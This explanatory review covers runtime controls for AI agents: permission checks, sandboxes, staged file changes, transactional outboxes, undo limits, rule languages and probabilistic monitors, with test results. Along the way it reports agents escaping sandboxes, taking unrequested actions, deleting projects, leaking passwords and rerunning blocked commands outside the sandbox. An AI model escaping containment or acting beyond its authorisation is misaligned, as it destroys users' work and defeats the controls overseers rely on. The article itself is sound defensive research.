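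In general, the gate can enforce an "always" rule if it can detect a violation from the actions so far. It can't enforce the "eventually" rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation.

### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming they could not compromise the enforcement software.

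An agent can still do unwanted things within its permissions. The 17.1% rate of unrequested actions mentioned earlier comes from tests of Claude Code in which researchers had removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. With that sentence in place, the rate was zero. A permission check would have allowed all of the unrequested actions, because the agent had permission for them. Rashidi also notes that every enforcement method in the review assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy.

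A sandbox runs the agent's commands in an isolated environment, so that a destructive command can damage only what is inside. One such system, IsolateGPT, separates the third-party apps that an agent uses, and Rashidi reports an overhead of less than 30% on most queries tested. Sandboxing limits the damage only if the agent cannot escape. For the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark, researchers deliberately built known weaknesses into sandboxes, and capable models found and exploited them.

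A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that deleted the project they were working on, or leaked passwords the sandbox had access to. Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as building or testing a program. Several agent products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, where the bound no longer applies.

### Changes that wait for approval

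Another approach is to let the agent act freely on a copy. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that stages every change. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they were real, but the original files don't change until the user approves. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Because YoloFS works on the files themselves, it catches changes made inside a script that a tool-call monitor would miss.

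YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11, and in eight the agent noticed the damage and reversed it.

In the other three, the agent thought the damage was intended. For example, one script copied a source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the deletion, but the test did not measure how often real users would notice it.

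Staging caused little disruption in routine use. On 112 ordinary file tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. But staging protects only against changes to files. It can't undo a program's reading of a password, so YoloFS has to block access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it.

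*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a whole task using transactions, groups of changes that a system accepts or discards together. File changes go into a shadow copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The software records which earlier results each change or message depends on, and checks everything before releasing it. It can therefore stop a message based on a log that contains a secret key, even if each step looked harmless and the message doesn't include the key. It can also reject a task that deletes more than a set number of files, the kind of rate bound an unrestricted agent lacks.

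Chen and colleagues tried this on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful action went ahead in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another five too late. *Cordon* stopped all 45, and in separate tests it undid an agent's failed steps in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. However, Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the types of violation that their rules describe, so the result is weak evidence about other types.

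The outbox also rules out some ordinary work. For example, an agent that needs a price from a supplier before it can continue will get no answer while its question waits for approval.

### Actions with no undo

*Cordon* can't recall a message after releasing it. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always roll back an agent's context, the text it works from, but can reverse its effects on the world only in part. Sometimes a second action can compensate for the first, as a refund does for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. But some effects have no compensating action, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. *Always-On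 Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

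A leaked file fails the third condition no matter how good the backup is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read data, and 115 in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, more than half are in the highest. Waghmare and Sufi's labels are provisional. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher class.

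Even a successful undo can do harm. In tests, restoring an agent's saved copy of a file also erased what another person had written since the save. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

### Rules over sequences of actions

Reading a private file and sending a message may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks whether the agent has read any data. If it has, the guard requires approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have required approval before that action in all 29 attacks, while a simpler rule requiring approval before every write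 would have done so in 18.

All 11 extra cases involved visits to web pages, which the guard counted as a way to send data out. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules for an agent. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The conditions can also refer to earlier actions.

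One test of the rules used a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the instructions in each of nine hazard categories and none in the tenth category. With the rules, it carried out none in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In tests with a programming agent, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%). These figures exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. People who inspected the flagged programs judged about one in six harmless. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds.

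Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks used to test them. Rules written by a language model stopped 87% of risky programs and sometimes missed sensitive files that were not among the model's examples. Another generated rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

Rules of this kind guarantee safety only if their conditions are accurate and the agent can't act without triggering them. Some conditions require judgement. Software can add up payments exactly but can only estimate whether an email contains personal information. If a checker has a 5% chance of missing each violation, independently of the others, an agent that attempts 20 violations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Ray adds that error rates measured without a gate may not hold once the gate is in use, because a blocked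 agent changes what it tries next.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also try to act before a violation is close. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The software describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination is followed by each of the others in recorded runs, then calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or warns it and lets it choose again.

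| Response in household tasks | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the robot at 90% led to less harm and more work done than stopping it at 50%. Stopping it at 90% prevented most of the harm but also most of the work.

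In driving simulations, a threshold of 30% caused no false alarms, and warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. The shortest warning would have been useless because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to calculate. With a threshold of 70%, some warnings came much earlier, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

The calculated probability is a forecast, not a bound. It assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next and that the agent behaves as it did in the recorded runs, so a new model may need new recordings. *ProbGuard* used 30 runs per task, although by its own analysis at least 530 are needed in the household setting to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

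### A bound for any model

Baheri and Wei avoid predicting the agent. Like a reach tube, which covers every permitted input, their calculation covers every choice that the agent could make. A filter lists the permitted types of call in each state, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a person. Let V_k(s) be the highest possible probability of harm within k more calls from state s. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 after HALT. Otherwise

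V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from state s to state s′, and V₀ is 0 in every state where no harm has happened. The formula assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted call.

The probabilities have to come from logs, so the method allows for error. It takes a fixed number n of recorded uses of each call in each state, and lets the true probabilities differ from the recorded frequencies by a total of

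β = √((2/n) ln((2^m − 2)R/δ)).

Here m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-call pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that any of these error limits is too small. The calculation then shifts up to β/2 of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous.

This can require many records. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, harm or no change, and caused no harm in 1,000 recorded uses. With R = 20 and δ = 0.05, the method must allow a 5.8% chance of harm per call, or 70% over 20 calls. A million harmless uses would reduce the 20-call figure to 3.6%. These figures are high partly because of the formula. With 1,000 harmless uses, a standard exact calculation for two outcomes would give about 11% over 20 calls. A call that the designer knows can't cause harm adds nothing to the bound, but leaving out an outcome that can happen invalidates the guarantee.

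In tests on a simulated file system, seven controllers, six of them built on language models, caused no harm in 1,050 runs behind a single filter. A simpler method that relied on the frequencies recorded in the logs certified the system as safe, but then failed because of a hazard that was absent from those logs.

The guarantee requires the chosen facts to capture what matters, with at most a small, stated error. It also assumes the software responds the same way whichever model makes the call, and that HALT is always safe. The last assumption can easily fail. An agent that has switched off a firewall to install an update may leave it off when it stops, and a server like the one the build script started may keep running.

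### When limits get in the way

The strongest argument for these limits is that they don't depend on understanding the model. Companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement may behave differently, but a $1,000 balance still caps spending at $1,000. Baheri and Wei likewise don't have to recalculate their bound for a new model, because it depends only on the filter and the software around it.

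Baheri and Wei point out that a filter that permits only HALT meets any risk limit but is useless. Their method therefore starts with everything permitted and removes calls one at a time, beginning with those whose removal reduces risk the most for the least loss of useful work. It still controls only the harms in its list of unsafe states, so if that list covers only overspending, the agent can still give away a customer list.

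Users may also switch off a limit that gets in their way. In 80 of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the problem. They attribute this partly to fatigue, since a single session can produce hundreds of requests. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Staging reduces the pressure to switch off limits because the agent can keep working while its changes wait. For payments or messages that can't wait, the user must still either approve each one or accept a known maximum loss.
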